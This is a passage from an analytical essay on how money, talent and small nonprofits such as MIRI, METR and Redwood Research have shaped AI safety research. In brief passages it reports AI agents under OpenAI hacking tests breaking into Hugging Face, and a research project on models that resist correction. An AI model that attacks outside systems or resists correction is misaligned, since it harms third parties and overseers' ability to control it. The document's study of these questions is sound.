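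Applications may not be a reliable measure of the supply of researchers, since they rose while NIH funding was increasing and kept rising when it fell. More applications to AI safety fellowships could likewise mean that more people want to enter the field, or that the same people are having more trouble finding a place.

Freeman and Van Reenen explained the slump with a simple model in which the number of researchers depends on how many enter and leave each year. If K is the number at work, I the number of newcomers, and d the share who leave each year, then

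K this year = I + (1 − d) × K last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 per cent leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five years, it must take in about 271 a year. It then needs only 100 a year to stay at that size, so openings for newcomers fall by almost two-thirds. If the field takes 20 years to double, it needs 128 newcomers a year while it grows and 100 afterwards, a much smaller drop. Rapid expansion is also more expensive if opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of opening one.

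AI safety grants may more than triple in 2026, a much faster increase than the NIH's. If very powerful AI could arrive within a few years, the field has good reason to hurry, because a slow expansion would come too late. But if a fellowship programme expands to serve a fast-growing field and that growth slows, the programme can soon be training people for jobs that no longer exist, even if the field never shrinks.

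### Do papers follow grants in AI safety?

In July 2026 one researcher published a table of 323 events in AI safety since 2005, including grants, important papers and the founding of organisations. To measure attention, the researcher also counted papers on arXiv, where computer scientists post their work, whose titles or abstracts contained phrases typical of each topic. The researcher then compared each topic's count with the number of papers it would have if its grants produced papers at the field's average rate. For example, if the average were 30 papers per $1 million, a topic with $1 million in grants and 1,110 papers would have 37 times as many as expected.

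Interpretability was about 37 times ahead on this measure. It had only about $1 million in listed grants, but the number of papers per year rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. AI governance, or policy work, showed the opposite pattern. Its grants in one series grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but it had fewer papers than its share of the money would predict. The table's author concluded that money and attention rarely arrive together, and that one often follows the other by years.

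The interpretability result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison leaves out several sources of money. It omits the salaries that companies pay many of the people who write these papers, the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and general grants to organisations that do interpretability among other things. Researchers may have entered interpretability without much philanthropic money, but other funding was available.

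Governance looks overfunded partly because arXiv is a poor measure of its output. A policy researcher may spend a year advising officials or drafting a standard without posting a paper there. A single grant can also change the totals greatly. In 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, three times the total for 2023.

The table has gaps that affect every topic. It lists only 79 grants, worth $764 million. It records about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, including government programmes, but eight philanthropic funders alone gave about $550 million in 2025. Some government entries are announced budgets, which may take years to spend. The author searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones. The author also acknowledged that the explanations for the patterns were open to dispute.

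The clearest case of attention growing without safety grants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Papers on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, largely because companies had adopted it as a standard way to train commercial models. Researchers took up the topic because it was useful and because understanding it could help them get jobs.

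### The collapse of FTX and the release of ChatGPT

Sudden changes are better evidence than long trends, because fewer other things have time to change. AI safety had two in November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and less than three weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT.

FTX's Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August 2022, and perhaps $32 million in total. Redwood Research, one of the largest known recipients, got $6.6 million in July. After FTX went bankrupt, new grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. This was a serious loss to a field whose three main philanthropic funders gave about $80 million in all of 2023.

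Research on other funding gaps suggests that such a loss affects staff quickly. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants had lapsed because of renewal delays. In the two years around the delay, the laboratories cut monthly spending by over 20 per cent on average and by over 90 per cent at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, and laboratories with other grants cut less. A later paper by Tham and three colleagues, "Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps", which the Good Science Project highlighted, looked at what happened to the employees. Its title suggests that some did not come back. The delays were often temporary, whereas the Future Fund closed permanently.

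Yet the number of safety papers more than doubled the year after FTX collapsed. The July 2026 table includes a field-wide count that lists each paper only once:

| Year | Safety papers on arXiv | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% |

Philanthropic money can't explain this acceleration in papers. In the same table, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety falls from $81.7 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024. The two figures come from different counting methods, and the organisation put the 2024 amount at about $50 million, but spending did not grow at a comparable rate by either estimate. ChatGPT is the more likely cause, because it made the risks easier to imagine, gave researchers a capable system to study, and led companies and governments to spend far more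 on AI.

Paper counts tend to overstate how many people entered the field. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of papers grew almost ninefold, while McAleese's count of technical researchers slightly more than doubled. The rest of the increase must have come from people he didn't count, from researchers publishing more, or from authors using safety vocabulary for work they would have done anyway. ChatGPT seems to have drawn a great deal of attention to safety, but it is unclear how much of that attention led to sustained work on the field's central problems.

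We also cannot tell how much faster the field would have grown if FTX had survived. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose sharply up to early 2023, but some may have come from people who had lost FTX money. The two events had opposite effects at nearly the same time, so the growth in 2023 shows only that losing a large donor did not stop people from entering the field.

The AI incidents of summer 2026 may provide a cleaner test of whether alarming news draws people into the field. There don't yet seem to be any figures on applications to safety jobs or fellowships since then. If applications have risen, the NIH's experience is a reason to check how many applicants are new to the field and how many places were available.

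### Paying researchers from other fields

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tries to bring in established researchers from other disciplines. Judging by the July 2026 table, it is worth about $34 million. If Myers's estimates applied directly, that sum would pay for a 30 per cent change in the work of only eight or nine scientists.

Its Canadian awards show how a smaller sum can attract established researchers. In February 2026 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR announced four projects that would each receive $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year, with a possible second year. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes them:

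- Zhijing Jin in Toronto will use game theory to look for guarantees that groups of AI agents behave safely.
- Linglong Kong in Alberta will study statistically whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists correction.
- Yonatan Kahn in Toronto will use simulated data from high-energy physics to test what models really learn.
- Bei Jiang in Alberta will adapt standard statistical tools for rare events to estimate how often language models fail dangerously.

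These researchers are bringing their existing methods to a new problem, which is much easier than starting over in an unfamiliar subject. This fits Myers's finding that scientists apply when the topic is close to what they already do. Their methods can also be good for AI safety, since Brooks reports that people who test language models have made little use of the standard tools for rare events.

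The awards are weaker evidence that money draws in complete outsiders. Jin, Kong and Jiang already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so the same organisation was supporting their work on AI. Some of the projects might have gone ahead without the new money, perhaps more slowly. To find out, the fund could compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed an award, as Myers did, and check both groups' publications after five years. If the winners have returned to their old topics by then, the grants will have paid for some useful papers but brought in few new safety researchers.

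One-year grants also make it hard for a professor to take on a doctoral student, who needs several years of funding. A longer grant could bring in a student who would build a career in the field, even if the professor later left it.

### Competing with AI companies

AI companies probably affect the supply of safety researchers more than any grant programme does. By the estimates given earlier, a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic costs about six times as much as an independent one. Nonprofits resemble the employers in Goolsbee's study that received no government money but still had to pay the higher wages.

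If a nonprofit's budget rises by 50 per cent but it has to raise pay by 20 per cent to keep its staff, it can employ 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25 times as many people. If competition from companies forces it to raise pay by 50 per cent, the whole budget increase goes to keeping the staff it already has. Its donors would then see much higher spending but no more research, and might wrongly conclude that there was nobody left to hire.

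Some economists argue that established companies also hire researchers defensively, to make them too expensive for potential competitors. This works best when researchers are scarce, because hiring then raises pay sharply. There is no good evidence that AI companies hire safety researchers for this reason, and the companies have obvious uses for their work. But nonprofits would have to pay the same higher salaries whatever the companies' motives.

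High company pay does not always reduce the amount of safety research. Someone who moves from a nonprofit to Anthropic's interpretability team still works on safety, often with far more computing power. The loss to safety research is greater when the person moves to work that makes models more capable, or leaves research that has to be independent of the company, such as METR's evaluations.

Over time, high salaries also encourage more students to learn machine learning, which gives safety organisations more people to recruit. Nonprofits pay less than companies, but some graduates will still choose them because they care about the problem or want freedom to choose their topics. The people nonprofits most lack are experienced researchers, who can usually expect the largest company offers.

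### How quickly money becomes researchers

The totals given earlier allow a very rough estimate for AI safety. Grants from the three funders that can be compared across years rose from about $80 million in 2023 to about $440 million in 2025. The number of people working outside companies and government roughly doubled or tripled over the same period, depending on how one adjusts the 2022 headcount. Each additional 1 per cent of grant money therefore came with about 0.4 to 0.65 per cent more people. The equivalent figure was 0.68 in the example where a 10 per cent larger budget bought 6.8 per cent more research time.

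This estimate could be too low, because part of the 2025 money will pay people in later years. It could also be too high, because ChatGPT both brought people in and made donors more willing to give, so some of the newcomers would have arrived without the additional grants. The headcounts are also unreliable. Still, the figures suggest that more money increases the number of researchers, but less than proportionally.

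Money seems to draw people into a field fastest at the start of their careers. A fellowship can give a newcomer some research experience in about ten weeks, and there are already many more applicants than places. While the NIH budget was doubling, laboratories could add postdocs within a few years. Donors can probably increase the number of junior AI safety researchers substantially within a year or two, as long as someone has time to supervise them.

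Established scientists from nearby fields can start soon after receiving a grant, but many will contribute only part of their time and may leave when the money ends. They are especially useful if they bring a method the field lacks or can supervise students in it. Hiring experienced researchers full-time will probably cost more, because they give up an established research programme and often a company salary.

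Developing new senior researchers takes much longer. Scientists who won their first major NIH research grant in 2005 were almost 43 years old on average, and doubling the NIH budget hardly changed the number of people running laboratories. AI safety is a younger and less formal field, and some people lead teams within a few years of joining it. Even so, if excellent researchers take five to ten years to stand out, most of those who enter because of the 2026 money will not be ready to lead new lines of research until the 2030s.

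## How have small nonprofits influenced what larger institutions research?

A nonprofit with a few dozen staff can increase the amount of AI safety research without hiring anyone, by changing what researchers at companies, universities and government bodies choose to study. Employers already pay these researchers, and many can supervise others. Influencing them might therefore ease the shortage of senior researchers sooner than training newcomers would.

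Such influence is easy to claim and difficult to check. Institutions rarely record why they took up a topic, and the nonprofits that claim the credit usually need donations. There are five likely routes, and each would leave different evidence:

| Route | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a problem | Researchers with no ties to the nonprofit start work on the problem and cite its description | The topic becomes popular some years later |
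| Producing a method or measurement | Other institutions use it in their own work and rely on updates to it | Journalists mention it |
| Training people who move on | Former trainees do different work from similar people who narrowly missed a place | A list of successful trainees |
| Convening | Guests soon start projects they had not planned before the meeting | A list of famous guests |
| Advising companies or governments | A rule or safety plan changes in the way the nonprofit recommended | Officials invite the nonprofit to speak |

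MIRI has tried all five, and it is old enough for a comparison of its budget with its influence over more than a decade.

### MIRI's budget and reputation

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

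In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI described how its priorities had changed. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly tried to build a community of people concerned about risks to humanity's survival. It turned to agent foundations in 2013, and in 2017 to alignment research that needed more engineering. Since 2023, it has put policy and public communication first.

The amounts in the table come from MIRI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The mentions come from a Google Scholar search for MIRI's full name, reported in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

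| Year | Income | Spending | Scholar mentions | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.9m | $0.6m | 7 | |
| 2011 | $0.9m | $1.0m | 6 | |
| 2012 | $1.6m | $1.3m | 6 | |
| 2013 | $1.7m | $0.7m | 29 | New name; turn to mathematics |
| 2014 | $1.1m | $0.9m | 61 | |
| 2015 | $1.7m | $1.7m | 72 | Puerto Rico conference |
| 2016 | $2.4m | $1.8m | 93 | First Open Philanthropy grant |
| 2017 | $5.9m | $2.1m | 128 | Engineering-heavy research begins |
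| 2018 | $5.7m | $3.7m | 134 | MIRI stops publishing most new research |
| 2019 | $4.8m | $6.1m | 127 | |
| 2020 | $7.8m | $7.7m | 138 | MIRI judges the 2017 research push a failure |
| 2021 | $25.6m | $6.8m | 120 | Two large cryptocurrency donations |
| 2022 | $1.9m | $5.3m | 117 | |
| 2023 | $1.9m | $6.9m | 122 | Turn to policy and the public |
| 2024 | $1.5m | $6.5m | no count | Agent foundations team leaves |

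Staff numbers are less complete. MIRI had three researchers in July 2015, and Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists 32 employees of all kinds for December 2022. Spending on pay partly makes up for the missing numbers. It was $0.2 million in 2010, $0.9 million in 2016, $4.1 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest, and $4.3 million in 2024.

Between 2013 and 2017, MIRI's yearly spending tripled and its mentions more than quadrupled. Between 2017 and 2020, spending more than tripled again, but mentions rose by only 8 per cent. MIRI got about 64 mentions per $1 million spent in 2014 and 18 in 2020.

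Mentions are a crude measure of influence. The search missed papers that used MIRI's ideas without naming it, and it included papers that disagreed with those ideas. The counts for 2010 to 2012 are too low because MIRI still had its old name. From 2018, MIRI kept most of its new research private in case it helped others build dangerous systems, so other researchers couldn't cite it. Still, it makes sense that each early dollar had more influence. Fewer than five people in the world were working on alignment full time in mid-2014, so almost anything MIRI wrote on the subject was new.

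The filings also show that MIRI spent less in the year after it received two large cryptocurrency donations. In May 2021 it received one worth $15.6 million and another, worth $4.4 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. It ended that year with net assets of $29.6 million, more than four times its annual spending. MIRI could spend only $2.5 million of the larger donation a year, but even with that limit it could have spent more than it did. More money could not solve its leaders' problem, which was that they no longer believed in their main research programme and had not found another they thought worth funding.

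In late 2021, MIRI set aside $200,000 to pay outsiders to write interactive stories annotated with the reasoning behind each step, as training data for AI models. It set aside another $1 million to expand the best efforts. According to Timelines Wiki, few people submitted anything, and MIRI closed the project in 2024.

At other times MIRI's work depended on particular people. In 2016 it published a research agenda on aligning machine-learning systems, the kind of AI that companies were building. A year later it scaled back this work because two of the main researchers had left and a third had taken leave. MIRI's income more than doubled that year. In its 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI said it was unsure how fast it could hire researchers and engineers, and therefore how much it would spend.

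### The Puerto Rico conference

Researchers who credit MIRI with early influence often point to a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, describes it as the Future of Life Institute's first conference. Timelines Wiki lists MIRI as a co-organiser in one entry but names only the Future of Life Institute in another. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director later that year, also names only the Future of Life Institute. MIRI seems to have contributed guests and papers.

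The guests at the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook; the presidents of two major AI associations; Elon Musk; and staff from Google DeepMind. The organisers kept journalists out and, to encourage candid discussion, barred guests from sharing one another's remarks without permission (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015).

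In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Soares recalled that he had expected to spend a conference defending the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but people quickly agreed there were hard problems ahead. MIRI had written a series of papers for the conference, setting out its technical agenda. Many researchers later signed an open letter, and an accompanying list of research priorities cited MIRI's earlier work extensively. Musk then gave $10 million for research grants.

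This is fairly good evidence that MIRI helped to state the problem. The list of priorities was for AI researchers in general, and MIRI's descriptions were among the few it could cite. Musk's donation was more than twice what MIRI had spent in the previous five years. Only $300,000 of it went directly to MIRI, so most of the money paid for research elsewhere.

Musk might have donated even without the conference. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out six months earlier, and Soares wrote that Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were all citing it. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford and an adviser to MIRI, and according to Timelines Wiki he built on concepts from its researchers. MIRI may therefore have influenced Musk through both the book and the conference, or Musk may have been ready to give for other reasons. Soares also had a reason to present MIRI as important, since its summer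 fundraiser began the day after he published his account.

Even with perfect records, credit would be hard to divide between organisations. Suppose Musk would have given nothing without the Future of Life Institute's conference, and the conference would have failed without MIRI's papers. Removing either organisation would then have cost the field $10 million, so each has a counterfactual impact of $10 million, although Musk gave only $10 million in total. A donor who adds up the impact each nonprofit claims can easily count the same result several times, even if every claim is true.

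MIRI's effect on donors may have mattered as much as its effect on researchers. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has said that MIRI shaped his views on AI safety. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million in 2025, about five times what MIRI spent that year. A few persuasive essays that reach the right donor can lead to far more research than their author could pay for, but one such donor doesn't show that essays normally have this effect.

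### Why MIRI reached newcomers more than machine-learning researchers

Starting in 2006, Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI. The posts led to LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers often became interested in AI risk. MIRI later published the posts as a book. It also ran a public conference called the Singularity Summit until 2012. In 2018, MIRI supported the launch of the Alignment Forum, which replaced MIRI's own smaller forum.

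The Alignment Forum has clearly helped people take part in the field without having a job in it, since McAleese found many of the independent researchers in his 2022 count through their posts there. But people who read long essays about AI risk may have been unusually likely to enter the field anyway. To estimate how many researchers MIRI's writing brought in, someone would have to ask them what first led them to the subject and what they would otherwise have done.

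MIRI also recruited more directly. In 2015 it held a three-week programme for mathematicians and computer scientists and six weekend workshops, which Soares said were meant to ease its shortage of researchers. MIRI hired several people from the programme. In 2018 it helped run eight workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI from 2011 until he left for Open Philanthropy in 2015, may have had more influence than any of these events.

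Established machine-learning researchers took up much less of MIRI's work. Between 2021 and 2023 the number of safety papers on arXiv more than doubled, but Google Scholar mentions of MIRI rose only from 120 to 122. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, introduced a new way to model cause and effect. According to Timelines Wiki, people in AI safety were interested in it, but specialists in causal inference did not adopt it.

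Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because MIRI's mathematical work before 2018 was public and MIRI continued to publish some research afterwards. Much of the mathematical work concerned idealised agents, and researchers who trained neural networks had no obvious way to use it in their next experiment. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite disagreeing with its technical approach. None of this settles whether the mathematics deserved more attention, because how widely an idea is used depends on more than whether it is right.

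### MIRI's verdict on itself

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research across the whole field had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI now writes on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

MIRI judges itself by whether someone will solve alignment before companies build smarter-than-human AI. An organisation can fail by that standard and still have changed what many people study. MIRI says it played a central role in building the field, but it does not count the field's growth as success. It believes most alignment researchers either work on problems outside the central difficulty or assume that difficulty away. If MIRI is right, it persuaded many people to enter the field but few of them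 to work on what it considered most important.

Some people close to MIRI disagreed with its conclusion. Lisa Thiergart, then on its staff, argued in a note to the 2024 strategy that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long term. She expected more from technical work that could convince decision-makers at AI companies than from a quick success with regulation. One reader of the strategy estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and thought this was too few to show that the problem was hopeless. That objection is reasonable, but it would apply equally to any problem that few people have tried to solve.

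Outsiders have found MIRI's record hard to assess because it doesn't publish a full list of projects with their costs. One employee rated the agent foundations work and the 2025 book as clear successes, and said the failed research push was a good bet that produced essentially nothing. The employee explained that MIRI seeks donors who will accept many failures for an occasional large success. A critic replied that such donors still need to know which projects succeeded, how anyone could tell, and what they cost. The critic is right, because donors can't tell from a few remembered successes whether MIRI made ten attempts or a hundred, and a strategy that expects many failures makes a complete record more important.

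Since 2024 MIRI has mostly tried to influence governments and the public. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called this its new top priority. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In June 2024 MIRI's agent foundations team left to work independently. MIRI still supports a little alignment research, but its new work includes other research, such as how governments could check whether others were keeping an agreement to stop frontier AI development.

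MIRI (2025) lists the results of this work after two years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking. MIRI staff took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and its chief executive testified to a committee of Canada's House of Commons. These are signs of access and attention, but none shows that a government changed a rule or funded new research because of MIRI. MIRI said it was not yet clear how much would lead to action.

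MIRI does not seem to have lost its donors by changing strategy, though it had feared it would. In December 2025 about 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. The total was the most MIRI had raised in a fundraiser, but little more than half its $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, together about seven times what the 350 people gave. Moskovitz co-founded Good Ventures, which had declined to fund MIRI's research a year or so earlier.

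### METR's measurement and Redwood's advice

METR's budget is roughly similar to MIRI's. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, compared with $6.5 million at MIRI. But companies, governments and forecasters can use METR's best-known work whether or not they share its worries about AI.

That work is the time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

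chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person takes, h is the model's time horizon, and k describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. If k were 1, that model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which would be its "80 per cent horizon".

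Other institutions now use METR's time horizon in their analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that METR's 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic used the horizon in *When AI builds itself* (2026) to argue that in 2027 AI systems might do tasks that take a person weeks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, who forecast when very powerful AI will arrive, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

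A government institute, a company and a group of independent forecasters, with different reasons to care about AI progress, all found the same measure useful. This is much better evidence of influence than a count of mentions. The measure gives one number in familiar units, and anyone can use it to compare a new model with an old one.

METR changed how the AI Security Institute and Anthropic measure and describe AI progress, which probably made their results easier to compare. Without METR, the AI Security Institute would still have tested models' hacking abilities, and Anthropic would still have published something about the speed of progress. It is unclear whether METR led either of them to study a question they would otherwise have ignored.

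The measure will stay useful only if METR can keep improving it. By May 2026, METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and at least one model had reached that level. Longer tasks are expensive to add because skilled people have to attempt them. Timing three people on one 40-hour task would take 120 hours of expert work, not counting the time needed to design the task and check the results. The people METR needs can earn high salaries at AI companies, so it needs both money and scarce skills.

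Redwood Research, which studies how developers can use AI systems safely even if the systems have harmful goals, works more directly with companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Redwood helped analyse the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their findings on the same day in August, and that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

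OpenAI had its own safety staff but still let outsiders examine the incident. This shows that Redwood and METR had enough expertise and credibility to be useful in a crisis, but not that their advice changed how OpenAI trains or tests its models. Establishing that would require comparing their recommendations with OpenAI's later decisions and checking whether OpenAI had already planned those changes.

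Redwood's funding grew before this role became public. The FTX Future Fund gave it $6.6 million in 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* (2026) lists a $5.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy in June 2023, and Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million in November 2025. That last grant is more than the roughly $34 million MIRI spent from 2010 to 2021. It reflects Coefficient's confidence in Redwood, whose influence will depend on how it uses the money.

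MIRI played a small part in Redwood's early years. It helped set up an office that Redwood shared with other safety groups, and it often referred applicants to Redwood who didn't suit its own unusual research. This help may have saved Redwood months of searching for staff and space, but few measures of influence would capture it.

### Examples from other fields

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons that Open Philanthropy could apply to AI risk. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and several other fields more quickly. He chose these fields partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016 and because good histories of them existed. Such histories tend to exist for fields that succeeded, so they can show how influence works but not how often attempts to gain it fail.

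In bioethics, a small amount of money seems to have had a large effect. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, foundations and other funders spent $10 million to $20 million on research centres, workshops and fellowships. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Doctors had written no textbooks for such courses, so schools used one by early staff of the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which was founded in 1971 with a foundation's money.

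Muehlhauser thought bioethics would have grown much more slowly without these funders, but that nobody could be sure. He quoted the historian Robert Baker, who compared the United States with Europe, where new medical technologies raised the same moral questions. American medical societies left the answers to individual doctors, while British and Dutch societies kept their authority over medical ethics. Bioethicists gained great influence in the United States but much less in Europe.

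A small group seems to have the most influence when larger institutions leave a subject alone. They were leaving AI safety alone in 2014, so a few MIRI researchers could describe the problem with almost no competition. Today AI companies employ hundreds of people on safety and can set their own research agendas. A new nonprofit that describes a problem in general terms is less likely to be noticed, unless it studies something companies avoid or can't study credibly.

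Training people can also be a cheap way to gain influence. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran economics courses for American judges, and by 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one. He also ran a fellowship that paid economists to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows became academics. Between 1985 and 1989, conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the economic study of law. Judges already had salaries and authority, so the courses needed only a few weeks of their time. Manne clearly got the judges' attention, though attendance alone does not show that they decided cases differently.

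In Muehlhauser's account of neoliberalism, supporters of free markets spent decades developing ideas and training academics before the economic crises of the 1970s made politicians look for alternatives. He suspects, however, their success depended heavily on business, because companies and wealthy people benefited from the policies and paid to promote them.

A similar difference may help explain why METR's work spread through AI companies more easily than MIRI's. A company can use a time horizon to show customers how capable its model is, while MIRI's proposed worldwide halt would close the company's most valuable projects. If so, how quickly companies adopt a nonprofit's work is a poor guide to its importance for safety.

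Advocates can also turn established scientists against a new field. Supporters of cryonics freeze people after death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. They sought publicity before doing much technical work and were dismissive of cryobiologists, who study living tissue at low temperatures. According to one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds, kept them out of professional societies and threatened to boycott their only supplier of storage vessels.

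Muehlhauser saw a similar conflict between chemists and supporters of molecular nanotechnology, who hoped to build almost anything with tiny machines that place individual atoms. When the American government started a large nanotechnology programme in 2003, it mostly excluded Eric Drexler, the field's founder, and funded more conventional chemistry and materials science. Muehlhauser was very unsure whether the hostility made much difference in either field, since scientists may have stayed away simply because the central claims looked doubtful.

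MIRI took some of the same risks. It published for a general audience before it had done much technical research, and its staff often criticised mainstream work on AI. The Future of Life Institute took the opposite approach when it hosted the Puerto Rico conference, where leading researchers talked in private without the press. This may have worked partly because the institute had no history of arguments with those researchers.

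In its current campaign, MIRI again puts publicity first and asks many AI researchers to stop their work. The campaign has more scientific support than cryonics ever did. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, endorsed the 2025 book. An organisation that wants governments to halt AI development may accept some hostility from researchers if its campaign wins over voters and officials. That hostility would do more harm to an organisation that still hoped to change what those researchers study.

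### Would companies have done this work anyway?

Sceptics argue that the companies would have done most of this research without the nonprofits. A company needs models that follow instructions and do not embarrass it, and it has far more money than any charity. RLHF spread because it made commercial models better, and interpretability grew quickly with little money from safety donors. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, before MIRI existed, about the worry that people might lose control of very intelligent machines. Safety research grew fastest after ChatGPT appeared, by which time MIRI had lost faith in technical work. On this view, capable AI systems made the problem obvious, and the nonprofits had little influence.

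This argument is convincing for research that makes products better, but weaker for research on failures that customers would not notice or that might appear only in systems much more capable than today's. A company that pays for such research bears the whole cost, while its competitors and everyone else share the benefit. The argument also fails for independent evaluation, because no company can be an outside judge of its own models. If METR did not exist, its likely substitute would be a government body such as the AI Security Institute.

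Altman and Musk were already citing Bostrom's book when they co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, which suggests that the sceptics are wrong to treat the companies' concern about safety as separate from earlier warnings. But those warnings may have increased the danger as well as the amount of safety research, if they helped persuade ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and worth building first.

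Timing matters even if companies would eventually have done everything the nonprofits did. McAleese counted 604 technical researchers in 2025. Suppose the field grows by 25 per cent a year and, without MIRI and its allies, would have grown in the same way but three years later. It would then have had 604 ÷ 1.25³, or about 309, researchers in 2025. With a one-year delay, it would have had about 483. Under these assumptions, the early work would account for 121 to 295 of the field's researchers.

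But that calculation holds only if a late start would have delayed everything afterwards. If ChatGPT would have brought in the same newcomers in 2023 anyway, most of the gap would have closed within a few years. The lasting benefit would then be what the early researchers had learned and could teach, which a headcount doesn't measure.

Citations provide limited evidence of influence. Those in the 2015 list of research priorities show that its authors knew MIRI's papers and found them relevant, but not what they would have written without those papers. Citations also miss the influence of ideas that have become so common that nobody remembers their source, and they overstate the influence of papers cited out of politeness.

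Staff who move from small nonprofits to larger institutions could have brought skills and ideas with them. Muehlhauser brought his knowledge of MIRI to Open Philanthropy, and researchers who train at a nonprofit often join a company. However, people who choose to work at a safety nonprofit probably cared about safety before they arrived, so their later work may not be due to the nonprofit's influence. A move is stronger evidence of influence if the person then starts something new at the larger institution, such as a research team or grant programme, and colleagues confirm that nobody else had planned to.

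MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, and the number of safety papers kept rising steeply until at least 2025. The field clearly no longer needed MIRI to grow. This is weak evidence about 2014, when losing MIRI would have removed most of the people working on the problem. But it suggests that a nonprofit can be important to a field for a few years and replaceable soon afterwards, so a donor impressed by its early record should check who else now does the same work.

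A nonprofit's influence is clearest where larger institutions have documented their use of its work, because they can say what they would use instead. METR could ask the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the forecasters what they would do if it stopped publishing time horizons. If they would develop their own tests within a few months, METR has mainly given them a common measure and a head start. If nobody else would pay skilled people to attempt tasks that take a week, losing METR would leave all of them without a measurement they now use.

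## How well can anyone predict which basic research will matter?

The argument that researchers' choices matter more than budgets depends on some people being able to tell early which problems are worth studying. If they can, a field gains a great deal by finding those people and following their lead. If nobody can, a funder does better to pay for many different approaches, which takes more money. AI safety research has too short a record to settle this question, but economists and government agencies have studied it in other sciences since the 1960s.

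Basic research tries to understand something without a particular application in view. The boundary is blurred, because a scientist may study a basic mechanism for a practical reason, and people who count basic research draw the line in different places. They also mean different things when they say that research mattered:

- Later researchers cite it, which is easy to count.
- People use it in practice, for example in a drug or a machine.
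- A later result needed it, and would otherwise have come much later or not at all.

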